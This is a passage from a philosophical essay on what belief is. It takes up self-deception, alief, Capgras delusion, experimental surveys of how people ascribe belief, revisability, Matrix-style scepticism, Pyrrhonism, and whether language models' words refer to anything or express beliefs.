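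He accepts some surprising consequences, for instance that a good chess computer has beliefs about its opponent's plans. He can exclude a thermometer, because treating it as a physical device explains its behavior at least as well as attributing beliefs to it does.

Ada passes this test too. An engineer beside the vat could try to predict her brain's next signals by tracing the activity of every cell, but it would be far more practical to assume that Ada thinks a tree stands between her and the bench and that she wants to sit down. Attributing a belief about the tree\* would predict the signals equally well. Dennett and Davidson both accept that incompatible interpretations can be equally good, and that there may then be no fact about which is correct. Davidson could still choose between them by appealing to what causes Ada's thoughts. If prediction is the only test, Ada clearly has beliefs,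 but the question of whether they are false beliefs about trees or true beliefs about a program may have no answer.

Ada's case is easy in one respect, because what she says agrees with what she feels and tries to do. Dispositionalists and interpretivists have more trouble with people whose words and conduct fit different beliefs.

### Sincere words and contrary conduct

A man who says "I believe that it's raining" reports something about his own mind and also commits himself to the claim that it's raining. Kloosterboer (2022), in *Substantial Self-Knowledge and the Necessity of Avowal*, takes both features to be essential to an avowal, and adds that we can avow only our own attitudes. We would expect someone who has made this commitment to take a coat. Philosophers have described several kinds of case in which a sincere speaker doesn't act as we would expect.

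Schwitzgebel describes Geraldine, whose teenage son Adam smokes marijuana. Over lunch she criticises a friend whose daughter uses drugs, and sincerely says that Adam has no such problem. Yet she is afraid when he comes home late with bloodshot eyes, and when he denies smoking she sees through him. We would probably call her self-deceived, but it is hard to say what she believes.

On the traditional model, Geraldine deceives herself in the way one person deceives another. A deceiver believes that something is false and gets someone else to believe it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* explains that a person who plays both parts must apparently hold two contradictory beliefs and must have brought this about on purpose. Audi (1982), in *Self-deception, action, and will*, replaces one of the two beliefs with an avowal. On his view, Geraldine unconsciously believes that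 Adam smokes, and she sincerely says that he doesn't without believing it. If Audi is right, a person can say something sincerely, with no intention of misleading anyone, and still not believe it.

On Alfred Mele's account, Geraldine believes what she avows and has no unconscious belief to the contrary. He holds that to be self-deceived, a person need only have evidence that she ought to find convincing and treat it in a biased way because of her wishes. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Departing from interpersonal models and related issues* gives the example of Edna, who wants Ed to be innocent. She may set out to investigate impartially, but she finds obscure evidence in his favour and overlooks plain evidence of his guilt. She ends up believing that he is innocent without ever intending to deceive herself. Audi objects that this leaves out the tension we expect in self-deception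 between what a person avows and what she knows. Geraldine's late-night fear supports this objection. A mother who simply believed that her son didn't smoke would have no reason to see through his denials. Mele could answer that she sometimes suspects the truth but doesn't believe it.

Sincere avowal and disposition can diverge even when there is no unwelcome truth to avoid. In "Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs," Schwitzgebel describes Juliet, a white philosophy professor who has studied the research on race and intelligence. She finds the case for equality compelling and has often defended it. But on the first day of term the black students never look bright to her. She is more surprised when a black student makes a clever remark than when a white student does, and this affects her marking. She may know all this about herself and be trying to change. Schwitzgebel also describes Kaipeng,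 who has accepted the Stoic arguments that death is not bad but trembles on the battlefield.

Gendler's *Alief and Belief* (2007) starts with visitors to the Grand Canyon Skywalk, a glass walkway that extends 70 feet from the canyon's rim, about 4,000 feet above the floor. A reporter watched one woman grip the side with one hand and a security guard's arm with the other, unable to move towards the transparent middle. Gendler argues that people who walk on the glass believe it is safe, since otherwise they would never have stepped onto it. She rules out other explanations of their hesitation. They aren't trying to fool anyone, and they aren't self-deceived, because they readily say that the glass will hold. They aren't gambling, like someone who leaves home without an umbrella, and they haven't forgotten that the glass is solid, or they would do something much more dramatic than hesitate.

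Gendler calls what makes them hesitate an *alief*. An alief is a bundle of associations, triggered by something in the surroundings, that combines a way of representing the situation with a feeling and an impulse to act. On the Skywalk it consists of the look of a sheer drop, fear, and the urge to step back. A belief moves us to act only together with a desire, whereas an alief triggers the response directly. Gendler finds the same thing in experiments by the psychologist Paul Rozin, whose subjects were reluctant to eat fudge shaped like dog faeces even though they knew it was ordinary fudge. She also noticed it in herself when she borrowed money because she had left her wallet at home, then searched her bag for the wallet to put the money away.

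The last case is Capgras syndrome, in which people say that an impostor has replaced someone close to them. One patient, known as DS, developed it after a head injury in a traffic accident. He told his doctor, "He looks exactly like my father but he really isn't." But patients like DS usually go on living with the supposed impostor. They don't call the police or look for the missing person.

Many philosophers have doubted that such a patient believes what he says, because he keeps to it whatever the evidence, doesn't act on it, and shows little of the horror or grief we would expect. Some have suggested that he is only imagining it. Andy Egan proposed a state halfway between belief and imagination, which he called "bimagination". Psychiatrists, by contrast, have long defined delusions as false beliefs.

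Not all delusions are so isolated. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, delusions about a single theme tend to stay cut off from the rest of a person's thinking, while people with delusions on many themes tend to elaborate them. Someone convinced that enemies are following him may quit his job and stop speaking to his family, which makes it much harder to deny that he believes it. So the Capgras patient's conduct gives philosophers a reason to doubt that the patient has a genuine belief, but that reason doesn't apply to delusions in general.

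### Which of them is the belief?

Gendler and Aaron Zimmerman hold that a person's considered judgement determines what she believes. On their view, Juliet believes in equality, and her reactions to students come from something other than belief. Zimmerman supports this by looking at how we criticise people. Suppose a driver reads that a bridge is closed, and the next morning sets off towards it out of habit. It would be odd to call him ignorant, or to try to convince him that the bridge is closed. Gendler adds that beliefs change in response to evidence, while habits change only through new habits. For both, a sincere avowal matters because it usually expresses the part of the mind that weighs evidence.

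Schwitzgebel thinks this contrast is too sharp. Automatic responses can adapt at once to new information. On the first day someone parks in a new place, for example, he may turn the right way out of the office without thinking. But considered judgements can be slow to change. Juliet's belief in equality is tied to her politics, and she might not give it up readily if the evidence changed. *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief* raises the same difficulty for two tests for belief, sensitivity to evidence and connection with a person's other reasoning. Our ordinary mental states pass both tests only imperfectly, and the essay recommends an account based on action instead.

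David Hunter thinks that, at least in many cases, a person's conduct determines what she believes. He holds that a person can have "alienated" beliefs, which she judges to be false, much as a smoker can have a desire for cigarettes that he rejects. Juliet would then believe that black people are less intelligent, although she disowns the belief. This is close to what her students need to know about her. But if Hunter is right, she could truly say "I believe this, and it is false", which sounds almost contradictory. Schwitzgebel also points out that Juliet's conduct includes arguing for equality and being shocked by open racism, so not all of it suggests that she holds the racist belief.

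He himself concludes that Juliet is *in between* believing and not believing. He compares her with a computer that is stable except after printing. He can call it stable if his son wants to play games on it, but he should call it unstable if a friend wants to print a dissertation. To describe it accurately, he would have to explain when it crashes instead of calling it either. Being in between is different from being unsure, because Juliet is fully confident when she argues for equality. It would be wrong to say that she gives it a 60 per cent chance.

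Schwitzgebel uses similar cases against two other proposals. Darrell Rowbottom suggested that people like Juliet switch beliefs as their situation changes. Schwitzgebel objects by asking what she believes while she mows the lawn and thinks about something else. He adds that she can undervalue a black student's essay on racial equality while agreeing with its conclusion. Brie Gertler's view seems to be that such a person holds both beliefs. Schwitzgebel finds this unhelpful until someone explains in which respects Juliet acts on each belief, and that explanation would already amount to the in-between answer.

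Others keep both sides of the split but give them different names, as Gendler does with belief and alief. *Self Knowledge and Resentment (2021)* distinguishes two senses of "belief" and two of "desire". A man's desire to smoke may be an urge, or it may be a commitment, something he thinks he ought to do. Juliet could likewise be committed to equality while being disposed to act otherwise. This explains why we criticise her for failing to live up to her own view but don't criticise the computer in that way for crashing.

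One verdict probably doesn't fit all these people. The visitor on the Skywalk says that the glass is safe, would bet on it and has walked out over the canyon, so she has almost all of a believer's dispositions. A dispositionalist can agree with Gendler that she believes the glass is safe, and treat her trembling as a small deviation. Juliet's deviations run through her working life, so it is more accurate to describe her as in between believing and not believing than to choose either one. Geraldine's case is different because she has a motive for not admitting the truth, which neither Juliet nor the visitor has.

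The choice of verdict also depends on what we want to use the word "belief" for. In *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief*, Schwitzgebel argues that we should reserve it for our overall ways of acting and reacting, because we ought to care about those most and because using the word this way encourages us to examine ourselves. He offers this as a reason to prefer one way of classifying people, and he doubts that there is a deeper fact about belief for metaphysics to discover. A representationalist, who thinks a belief is stored in the mind and *causes* what a person says and does, won't be satisfied with a list of the things she tends to say and do.

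In *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, Moore and Botterill (2023) argue that Schwitzgebel's additions to the older dispositional theory do not succeed. They also treat his theory's advantage in handling in-between cases as merely alleged. Schwitzgebel himself allows that an inner representation may play only part of the role that a belief normally plays, so a representationalist can recognise in-between cases too.

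These philosophers disagree about much, but hardly any of them treats sincere words as enough by themselves to establish belief. Even Gendler and Zimmerman rely on the reasoning that normally lies behind the words. Ada's avowal that there is a tree in front of her is therefore some evidence that she has a belief, but better evidence is how well the avowal fits with everything else she is ready to think, feel and try to do.

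### What people say about Don

Philosophers on several sides of the debate about delusions have assumed that most people would hesitate to attribute a belief to someone like DS. *When Words Speak Louder Than Actions* (Rose, Buckwalter and Turri, 2014) tested this assumption in five experiments with American adults recruited online.

In the first, 121 people read about Don, who recovers well from a head injury but tells everyone that an impostor has replaced his wife, Katherine. In one version he keeps eating, sleeping and going to the cinema with her, and in the other he refuses to. Between 90 and 100 per cent of participants in every group said that Don believed, or at least on some level thought, that she was an impostor, and his conduct made no significant difference to their answers.

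The second experiment, with 202 participants, varied whether Don calls Katherine an impostor once or every day. In both versions, he goes on treating her as his wife. Each participant rated one statement about him from −3 (strongly disagree) to 3 (strongly agree). The average ratings were as follows.

| Statement | Don says it once | Don says it every day |
|---|---|---|
| He believes that she is an impostor | −0.76 | 1.54 |
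| He thinks that she is an impostor | 0.19 | 1.50 |
| He believes that she is his wife | 0.88 | −0.35 |
| He thinks that she is his wife | 1.40 | 0.68 |

The figures 0.19 and −0.35 do not differ reliably from zero. People judge Don's belief by his conduct when he says it only once, but mainly by his words when he says it daily. Rose and colleagues conclude that most people treat frequent assertion as a stronger sign of belief than a long record of other behaviour.

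Participants also said that the Don who repeats himself *thinks* both that Katherine is an impostor and that she is his wife. To check that this didn't come from averaging over people who disagreed, Rose and colleagues asked 55 new participants to rate both statements. Those who judged what Don "thinks" agreed on average with both (1.63 for impostor, 0.70 for wife). Those who judged what he "believes" agreed only that he believes she is an impostor.

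So ordinary speakers may already use something like a two-state view, on which a person can think on some level that something is true without quite believing it. An advocate of in-between belief could read the same ratings differently. People judging a man with divided dispositions may agree with two conflicting statements because they have no way to say "partly".

In the fourth experiment, 137 participants chose between belief and imagination. Ninety per cent said that Don "at least on some level thinks" it rather than that he is "just imagining" it, but only 63 per cent chose "actually believes" over "just imagines". More than a third therefore agreed with the philosophers who say that such patients only imagine things. This is weak support for the conclusion of Rose and colleagues that people see these delusions as *typical* beliefs. The same participants said firmly that Don should not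 believe it, given his evidence, so they weren't attributing the belief to him because they found it reasonable.

In the last experiment, 120 people read about a man who accuses his boss of being a foreign spy. He has either a delusional disorder or a passion for mystery novels, and he makes the accusation either once or every day. Repetition raised the average rating for "he believes that his boss is a spy" from 3.53 to 5.43 for the deluded man, but only from 3.37 to 4.27 for the novel reader. If the seven-point scale ran from 1 to 7, as these figures suggest, people were close to neutral about the novel reader who repeats his accusation daily. They may have suspected him of playing a game. Repetition seems to raise belief ratings much less when there is an obvious reason to doubt that the speaker means what he says.

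In a later and much larger study, *Behavioral Circumscription and the Folk Psychology of Belief*, Rose, Machery and colleagues (2017) gave the story of Don and Katherine to 5,788 people in 22 countries, in 17 languages. They analysed the answers of the 5,554 who passed a comprehension question. When Don avoided his wife, 91 per cent said he believed she was an impostor, and 80 per cent said so when he went on living with her as before.

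The larger sample confirmed that most people attribute the belief, but it also showed an effect of conduct that the first experiment, with about 30 people in each group, was too small to detect reliably. The effect appeared at 16 of the 26 sites and was usually small, but contrary conduct lowered the rate of attribution by 27 percentage points in Mongolia and by 34 in Guangzhou, China. In Iran, people were divided about the Don who stays with his wife.

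Rose, Machery and colleagues propose that people use the two kinds of evidence in a fixed order. They look first at what a person sincerely asserts, and if there is a sincere assertion, they ignore the rest of his behaviour. Not everyone can be following this rule, since conduct changed some people's answers, but the proposal allows for a minority who do otherwise. Another difficulty is that participants in 2014, as the table above shows, tended to deny that Don believed his accusation when he made it only once, although he had made it to Katherine's face. This fits the rule only if they doubted his sincerity. But then they must have judged his sincerity partly by what he did afterwards, which means they were using his conduct.

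The evidence about sincerity is also thin. The 2017 study relied on an informal poll of 25 English speakers, all of whom thought Don was probably sincere, and on the opinions of colleagues who had run the study in other languages. It used only one story, and participants had to say either that Don believes his wife is an impostor or that he doesn't, with no option to say that he partly believes it.

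Given these experiments, a philosopher can't argue that the Capgras patient lacks a belief on the grounds that ordinary people would refuse to attribute one. Rose, Buckwalter and Turri accept that their results don't affect other projects. A philosopher may still argue that people ought to use the word "belief" differently, and a neuroscientist may study what produces a delusion without using the word at all. An experiment on how people use the word also can't show whether patients like DS have an inner state that works the way other beliefs do.

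The results are even less informative about the content of Ada's beliefs. Everyone who read about Don knew what he meant by "impostor" and only had to decide whether he believed what he said. People who heard Ada talk about trees every day would probably say that she believes in them, but they would be assuming that her word "tree" means what theirs does.

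## When the deception is suspected or revealed

Ada's words, feelings and attempts to act are consistent with one another, but the computer has never given her a reason to doubt that she lives among trees. Many philosophers think that beliefs are states that respond to evidence. If so, we could learn more about a deceived reasoner by telling her the truth, with proof, and seeing what changes.

Ben is again the easy case. Suppose an engineer speaks to him through the computer, explains what happened last night, and proves it by making the tree in front of him vanish and return on request. Ben is horrified, stops trying to walk round the tree, and says, "I thought there was a tree there, and I was wrong." It would be hard to deny that he had believed it. A reasoner who sees the proof and carries on as before is more puzzling.

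### Must a belief be able to change?

Helton (2020) argues in *If You Can't Change What You Believe, You Don't Believe It* that a mental state that can't be revised in response to evidence is not a belief. On her *revisability view*, if a person believes something and has strong evidence against it that nothing else undermines, she can revise the belief using the psychological mechanisms and skills she already has. Revising it can mean giving it up, suspending it or holding it less firmly. She needn't be able to do this at will, just as people can fall asleep or recognise a friend's voice without choosing to.

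Helton requires only that believers be *able* to follow the evidence, and she cites research in which people moderated their views when encouraged to consider the other side. Others make the stronger claim that believers are strongly *inclined* to follow the evidence. This threatens to disqualify many ordinary beliefs, because people often cling to their opinions despite contrary evidence.

1. If someone believes that P and has strong, undefeated evidence against it, she rationally ought to revise the belief.
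2. If someone rationally ought to revise a state of mind, she can do so with the mechanisms and skills she already has.
3. So if someone believes that P and has such evidence, she can revise the belief.

One objection to the opening premise is that we have no duties about what we can't control, and we can't control our beliefs. Helton answers with the example of remorse. A woman whose friend has hurt her may resent the friend's lack of remorse more than the original injury, and learning that the friend had been pretending to feel sorry would not help. We therefore expect people to *feel* remorse, although it is doubtful that anyone could produce an emotion on demand, even for a large reward. Helton argues that we blame people for whatever reflects what they care about. A lack of remorse reflects too little concern for others, and holding a belief on poor evidence can reflect too little concern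 for truth.

Helton supports the other premise by pointing out that someone who can't read Mandarin has no duty to revise her opinions in light of a Mandarin text. But this might be only because the text gives her no evidence. Helton therefore adds the example of a woman midway through a long mathematical proof, who has all the evidence for a difficult conclusion but is at the limit of what her mind can process. It seems wrong to say that she ought to draw a conclusion she can't reach.

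Sharon Ryan offered a counterexample to principles of this kind. You love a friend so much that you can't believe she stole from you, despite overwhelming evidence, and yet you ought to believe it. Helton agrees that you ought to, provided that only your affection stands in the way. Affection is a state of mind rather than a mechanism or skill, and you would change your mind without it, so you still have the ability to do so. A person can therefore fail to change their mind when a deception is revealed and still have had a genuine belief.

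### Sheryl's Fridays

Helton's own test case is Sheryl, who has good evidence that her local farmers' market takes place on Fridays. A small brain lesion leaves her unable to revise this one opinion. She sees flyers announcing that the market has moved to Sundays, her friends repeatedly tell her so, and she comes across the market on a Sunday. She still tells people that it is on Fridays, and every Friday she turns up with her bags and shopping list. Most of us would say that she believes the market is on Fridays, but Helton has to deny this.

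Helton replies that sincere assertion, action and inference do not guarantee belief. Like Audi, she thinks that a self-deceived person may sincerely say something without believing it. Someone pretending to be an elephant acts on the pretence, and a geometry student can draw conclusions from the supposition that some triangle has four sides. Helton argues that even all three signs together are not enough, using the example of Carolyn, the teenage heroine of the novel *Uncle Vampire*. Carolyn sincerely says that her uncle is a vampire, acts on this and reasons from it. The fantasy helps her cope with her real belief that he is molesting her. Helton thinks it is more natural to call the fantasy a pretence than a belief, since it would be very odd for one belief to be sustained by another that conflicts with it.

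But Sheryl has no conflicting belief and no painful truth to hide from. Her case is also awkward for Helton's view. Suppose the lesion occurs on a Monday and the first flyer goes up a week later. During that week, Sheryl thinks, says and does just what her neighbour does. Helton's view implies that the neighbour still believes the market is on Fridays, while Sheryl stopped believing it on Monday without noticing any change.

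Helton accepts that her view revises ordinary usage and uses the two premises to justify doing so. But she rejects a similar rule, that we ought to *form* beliefs in response to good evidence, because it might imply that humans have few or no beliefs, given some psychological research suggesting that people automatically believe whatever they entertain. An opponent could treat Sheryl as a reason to restrict the rule about revision in the same way. Helton can answer that excluding a few odd cases is much less serious than excluding nearly all beliefs. A dispositionalist would exclude neither, since Sheryl could count as an in-between case who has most of a believer's profile but lacks one important part of it.

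### Ada could change her mind

Ada has never ignored evidence against her belief in trees, because none has reached her. In Helton's example, someone wrongly thinks that Missoula is the capital of Montana and happens never to learn otherwise. This counts as a belief as long as the person would revise it if they met the evidence. Ada changes her mind every day, as when she takes a tree for an oak, looks at its leaves and decides that it is a beech. She will never get evidence that there are no trees, but only because the program as it stands won't provide it.

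It would be harder to tell her about the deception than to tell Ben. If Putnam is right, she would not understand the words "brain" and "vat" as the engineer means them. He would have to teach her new words or use words that Chalmers considers neutral.

Suppose the engineer succeeds. If Chalmers is right, Ada should conclude that trees are made of bits and keep believing in them. Her continued belief in trees would then not show that she was unable to give it up. The engineer would have disproved only her opinion about what trees are, and she would have revised that opinion.

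### Neo on the hovercraft

At the start of the film *The Matrix*, as Chalmers describes it, Neo thinks that he lives in a city, that he has hair and that it is 1999. Then he takes a red pill offered by a man called Morpheus and finds himself on a hovercraft among rebels, who tell him that machines had kept him in a simulation. He believes them. Elga (2003), in *Why Neo was too confident that he had escaped the Matrix*, argues that Neo is right to think that something strange has happened to him but has too little reason to be confident about what it is. Several kinds of story fit his experience:

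- *Escape*: his city life was a simulation, and he has left it for the real world.
- *Trap*: his city life was real, and the pill put him into a simulation of life as a rebel.
- *Transport*: his city life was real, and the pill took him to another real place, where rebels wrongly think that they have escaped from a simulation.
- *Simulation throughout*: both lives are simulated. He may have moved up one level from a simulation within a simulation, or he may be in a single simulation that provides the experience of being an action hero.

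Elga gives no numbers, but invented ones can illustrate the reasoning. Suppose that before taking the pill, Neo would have put the combined probability of these stories at only one in a thousand, and would have thought Escape the most likely of them.

| | Before the pill | On the hovercraft | After learning that he is "The One" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary life | 99.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Escape | 0.04% | 40% | 7% |
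| Trap | 0.03% | 30% | 55% |
| Transport | 0.01% | 10% | 2% |
| Simulation throughout | 0.02% | 20% | 36% |

Waking on the hovercraft rules out an ordinary life. The other stories fit the experience equally well, so each becomes more likely by the same factor. Neo should now be almost certain that one of them is true, but Escape is still probably false.

Neo then learns that he is The One, a saviour with special powers. Elga points out that this counts against Escape. If Neo has joined a band of rebels, it is very unlikely that he would be their saviour, whereas a simulation may well give its subject a special role. Suppose the chance of his being The One is 1 in 100 on Escape or Transport and 1 in 10 on the other two stories. Multiplying each figure in the middle column by the matching chance gives 0.4, 3, 0.1 and 2, which add up to 5.5. Escape's share is 0.4 out of 5.5, or about 7 per cent.

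The result depends on the starting figures. If Neo had given Escape 99 per cent on the hovercraft and divided the rest between Trap and Simulation throughout, Escape would still have about 91 per cent at the end. But he would need a reason to favour Escape so strongly. Elga mentions the theory that sceptical hypotheses are inherently less plausible than the hypothesis that our senses are basically reliable. That theory doesn't clearly favour Escape, which also implies that Neo's senses have deceived him for most of his life.

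Ada would face the same problem with the engineer. His proof reaches her through the machine that he says has deceived her, so the better he shows that her experiences can be faked, the more reason she has to wonder whether he is fake too. If she hesitates, she may be responding sensibly to the evidence. Even a false disclosure can show that someone can revise a belief. If Trap is the true story, Neo was wrong to stop believing in his life in the city, but he still showed that he could revise that belief.

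### Doubt that ends at dinner

Other people come to suspect a deception just by thinking about arguments. In *Conclusion of this book*, the last section of Book 1 of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume writes that after long study of the contradictions in human reason, he is ready to give up all belief and "can look upon no opinion even as more probable or likely than another". He asks where he is and what beings surround him, and imagines himself in deep darkness, unable to use his limbs or his mind. Reason can't cure him, but after he spends three or four hours dining, playing backgammon and talking with his friends, his speculations seem "so cold, and strain'd, and ridiculous" that he has no heart to return to them.

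Hume's doubt was sincere, since it frightened him, but even in the study he presumably trusted his chair to hold him. We could say that he stopped believing in the chair for an hour, or that he believed in it all along and only felt as if he didn't. If belief is a pattern of dispositions, he was temporarily somewhere between belief and disbelief, because he felt doubt but kept the habits of someone who believed.

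Hume's ordinary beliefs return when he dines with friends, but this doesn't refute his sceptical arguments. He says that we should keep our scepticism in all the affairs of life, and that a true sceptic will be as modest about his doubts as about his convictions. In his view, the beliefs return because they come from habit and imagination, and never rested on the reasons that his arguments destroyed.

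Helton's condition concerns our ability to respond to evidence that a belief is *false*, so we might meet it, and really believe in the things around us, even if we can't help believing in them. Hume's arguments take away his reasons for thinking his dinner is real, but they don't give him evidence that it is unreal. If an engineer made the dinner vanish on request, Hume would have such evidence, and nothing in his story suggests that he would be unable to respond to it.

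### Whether a sceptic can act

Hume later challenged the Pyrrhonists, ancient sceptics named after Pyrrho. If everyone adopted their principles, he wrote, all talk and action would stop and people would sit in total lethargy until they died of want. He didn't expect this to happen, because "nature is always too strong for principle" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ancient Skepticism*).

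The charge was already about two thousand years old. According to one ancient biography, Pyrrho took no precautions against carts, precipices or dogs, and survived because his friends went everywhere with him. This may have been a caricature, and Aenesidemus, a later leader of the movement, denied that Pyrrho behaved so foolishly. The physician Galen asked whether a Pyrrhonist would stay in bed after sunrise because he wasn't sure it was day, or stay on board while everyone else left the ship, wondering whether the apparent land was land.

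Arcesilaus, a sceptic in Plato's Academy, answered that when a hungry man sees his favourite food, the sight and his hunger are enough to make him eat, without any judgement that the food is there. Sextus Empiricus, whose books are the main source for Pyrrhonism, describes a whole life lived this way. The Pyrrhonist sets out arguments for and against each claim until they balance, finds himself unable to judge, and unexpectedly becomes calm. He then follows his perceptions, his bodily needs, local customs and the skills of his trade, so he still leaves a room by the door as other people do.

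Scholars disagree about whether a sceptic who suspends judgement has beliefs. Barnes (1982), in *The Beliefs of a Pyrrhonist*, calls sceptics "rustic" if they have no beliefs and "urbane" if they keep ordinary beliefs but suspend judgement on, roughly, philosophical and scientific matters.

Burnyeat (2009), in *Pode o cético viver seu ceticismo?*, the Portuguese translation of an essay from 1980, defends the rustic reading. Sextus uses "true" only of how things really are, not how they appear. To believe something is to accept it as true, so someone who suspends judgement about how things really are has no beliefs left. When he says that honey seems sweet, he is only acknowledging what is happening to him. In Burnyeat's example, the Pyrrhonist wants to be as unable to believe anything as we are to believe that the number of stars is even. If a tyrant threatens to kill the Pyrrhonist's family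 at dawn unless he does something unspeakable, he isn't troubled about whether the threat is real or whether obeying would be wrong. His upbringing will incline him to do one thing or another, but he sees no reason to prefer it. Burnyeat compares this to the philosopher Paul Feyerabend's explanation of why he didn't jump out of the window. Feyerabend said he noticed his fear, and its effect on him, without endorsing any reason for it.

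Burnyeat thinks that this life is ultimately incoherent, because it requires a person to treat his own impressions as having no more authority for him than anybody else's. The sceptic's philosophical remarks are also a problem, because "Everything seems relative" sounds like an opinion, whereas "Honey seems sweet" may report a taste. Hauptli (2005) suggests that the sceptic could reply that habits of thought force him to assent to such claims, much as the honey forces the taste on him. A critic can then ask whether the sceptic believes this explanation. Barnes describes another defence, on which the sceptic may express how things strike him without stating a belief, just as a crying child expresses her pain without stating that she is in pain.

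Frede (1987), in *The Skeptic's Beliefs*, defends the urbane reading. He relies on a passage in which Sextus distinguishes two senses of the Greek word *dogma* and denies only that the sceptic has dogmas in the narrower sense of assent to the non-evident things that the sciences investigate. If we ask someone coming indoors whether it is still raining, his unhesitating "yes" expresses a belief. Frede sees no reason to think that a Pyrrhonist would answer differently or mean something different by the answer. The Pyrrhonist only lacks a view about the true nature of things. Similarly, a drinker may accept a chemist's explanation that sweetness does not really exist, only chemical properties that make wine taste a certain way, and still believe that her wine is sweet. Chalmers's Ada treats her trees in much the same way.

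The texts support both sides. Barnes notes that many of Sextus's arguments, such as those against causes and time, would destroy everyday opinions along with scientific ones, yet Sextus also presents himself as a champion of ordinary life. Vogt argues that Sextus's most important replies to critics depend on assent to appearances rather than on a special kind of belief that the sceptic may keep.

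Both sceptics leave by the door, so that behaviour can't settle the matter. Their reactions to the tyrant's threat would distinguish them better. A sceptic with ordinary beliefs would presumably be terrified and want to know whether the message was genuine. One who really felt no concern about its truth would lack so many of a believer's dispositions that it would be reasonable to say he had no belief about it. But it is doubtful that anyone could reach that state by argument alone, and Hume's evening with his friends suggests that it would not last.

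### Reasoning back from the reaction

Ben's reaction to the engineer is good evidence that he believed in the tree earlier that morning. He was surprised, he gave up the belief only when he had proof, and he must have given up other beliefs with it, such as that the path would take him home. The geometry student drops her supposition about the triangle without surprise, because she never thought it was true.

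This inference assumes that Ben's mind worked the same way before the disclosure as after it. If Sheryl's lesion had occurred the night before she saw the first flyer, her failure to respond would be no evidence of what she had believed the previous week.

When a disclosure changes nothing, we need to find out why. Ada might keep saying there is a tree in front of her because she can't stop, because she distrusts the engineer, or because she has decided that trees consist of bits. We could ask what she would accept as proof and what she now thinks trees are. The same questions are worth asking when a language model keeps repeating an invented fact after being challenged.

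Even if Ada changed her mind completely, that wouldn't settle what her belief had been about. Suppose she tells the engineer, "I was wrong. There was never a tree there." By then she may have learned to use "tree" as he does. She may also be unable to say what she used to mean by it, just as Smith couldn't tell whether his thought from the year before was about water or XYZ. She would be right that there had never been a tree in front of her, but if her word had referred to a feature of the program, what she believed that morning was also true.

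## Whether a language model's words are about anything

If a text-only language model's word "tree" doesn't refer to trees, the model can hardly believe anything about them. The dispute over Ada's word "tree" therefore applies to models too, although a model, unlike Ada, is indirectly linked to trees through the people who wrote its training text.

### A machine that only talks

Putnam's 1981 chapter *Brains in a vat*, which contains his argument about envatted reasoners, also describes a machine that can hold a perfect conversation. In the test Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which. Putnam turns this into a "Turing Test for Reference", which a machine passes if the judge can't tell its talk from that of someone whose words refer to things.

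He denies that passing would show that the machine's words refer. The machine he imagines has no sense organs and can do nothing except produce sentences in response to sentences. It talks well about apples but could not recognise one. If we connected two of these machines, they would go on talking about apples even if the rest of the world vanished.

The machine lacks two sets of rules that ordinary speakers follow. *Language entry rules* lead from experience to words, as when a speaker sees an apple and is ready to say "I see an apple". *Language exit rules* lead from words to actions other than speaking, as when she says "I'm going to buy some apples" and sets off for the shop. In Putnam's view, a machine without either set of rules is only playing with syntax, and its sentences are no more about apples than the ant's line is about Churchill.

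The exit rules may matter less than the entry rules. Strawson's weather watchers can never act on what they think, but if they could see rain and report it, it would be odd to deny that they were talking about rain. The case of the vanishing world is also less decisive than it looks. Putnam himself says we can refer to Churchill although he is no longer alive. If all apples vanished in summer, a hermit who had heard no news since spring would go on talking about them, and he would still mean apples.

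The hermit has eaten apples. The machine is connected to apples only through its programmers, and Putnam thinks this connection is too weak for its words to refer to them. A text-only model has a similar connection through the people who wrote its training text, and much of the recent debate is about whether that is enough.

### Nothing to check its words against

*Talking About Large Language Models* (Shanahan, 2022) is about belief rather than reference. Shanahan separates the bare model from the system that engineers build around it. The bare model only predicts which words are likely to come next. It continues "The first person to walk on the Moon was" with "Neil Armstrong" and "Twinkle twinkle" with "little star". It performs the same operation both times, although the first continuation states a fact and the second completes a line from a nursery rhyme.

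His argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Nothing has beliefs about the world we share unless it can update them in the light of evidence from that world.
2. A bare model has no access to an outside reality against which it could measure its words, and it can't check them against the agreement of other speakers.
3. So a bare model has no beliefs about the world.

Shanahan thinks that a bare language model does not literally know things, because it stores knowledge the way an encyclopedia does. We might say that Wikipedia "knew" that Burundi is south of Rwanda, but we would not mean it literally.

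He reached the same verdict on simple question-answering systems but was less firm about more complex ones. He thought it would be more tempting to say that a system had beliefs if it regularly consulted factual websites and corrected itself, or if it made guesses about an image, checked them and learned from its mistakes. Most image systems of the time instead relied on correlations, so a system might report a dog because there was a kennel in the picture. He never claimed that a system based on a language model could not, in principle, have beliefs.

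A small change in the wording of a question can make a model behave very differently. In 2023, Shanahan and colleagues raised the different worry that this makes it hard to see the model as pursuing a single goal, and Goldstein and Levinstein discuss it in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026). Giving a model access to the world wouldn't remove this worry, which is about how stable the model is.

Applied strictly, Shanahan's first premise implies that Ada has no beliefs about the world we share, because she gets no evidence from it. But Ben gets none this morning either, and it would be absurd to conclude that he lost all his beliefs overnight. A more plausible requirement is that a believer must be able, or must once have been able, to test its beliefs against *some* reality outside itself. Ada meets this requirement because signals from the program can show her she was wrong about a tree,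 although her beliefs may then be about the program, as Chalmers would say. She would fail only if testing also required other speakers, the condition she already had trouble meeting on Davidson's view.

The model may also meet the weaker requirement. Training compares each of the model's guesses about the next word with the word that actually came next, and adjusts the model to make such errors less likely. Text corrects the model much as the program corrects Ada, so perhaps the model has beliefs and they are about text. Shanahan mentions the suggestion that a model "knows" which words usually follow which. Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, reports Ruyant's similar conclusion that models represent what it would be appropriate to write rather than the world. In the notation used for Ada, the model's word "oak" would refer to an oak\*, a pattern in what people write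 about oaks.

Goldstein and Levinstein give a reason to resist this conclusion. A model might represent the world *in order to* predict text, since some grasp of physics would make the next word of a physics textbook easier to predict. Scientists infer what invisible particles are doing from instrument readings, and they don't conclude that the particles are patterns in the readings. Goldstein and Levinstein cite an experiment by Shai and colleagues in which models received only sequences generated by a hidden process. The models' internal states came to match what an ideal reasoner would believe about that process. This shows that a model can represent the source of its data as well as the data. But an artificial process is very different from an oak, and we can't tell from the experiment how much of the world behind ordinary text a model represents.

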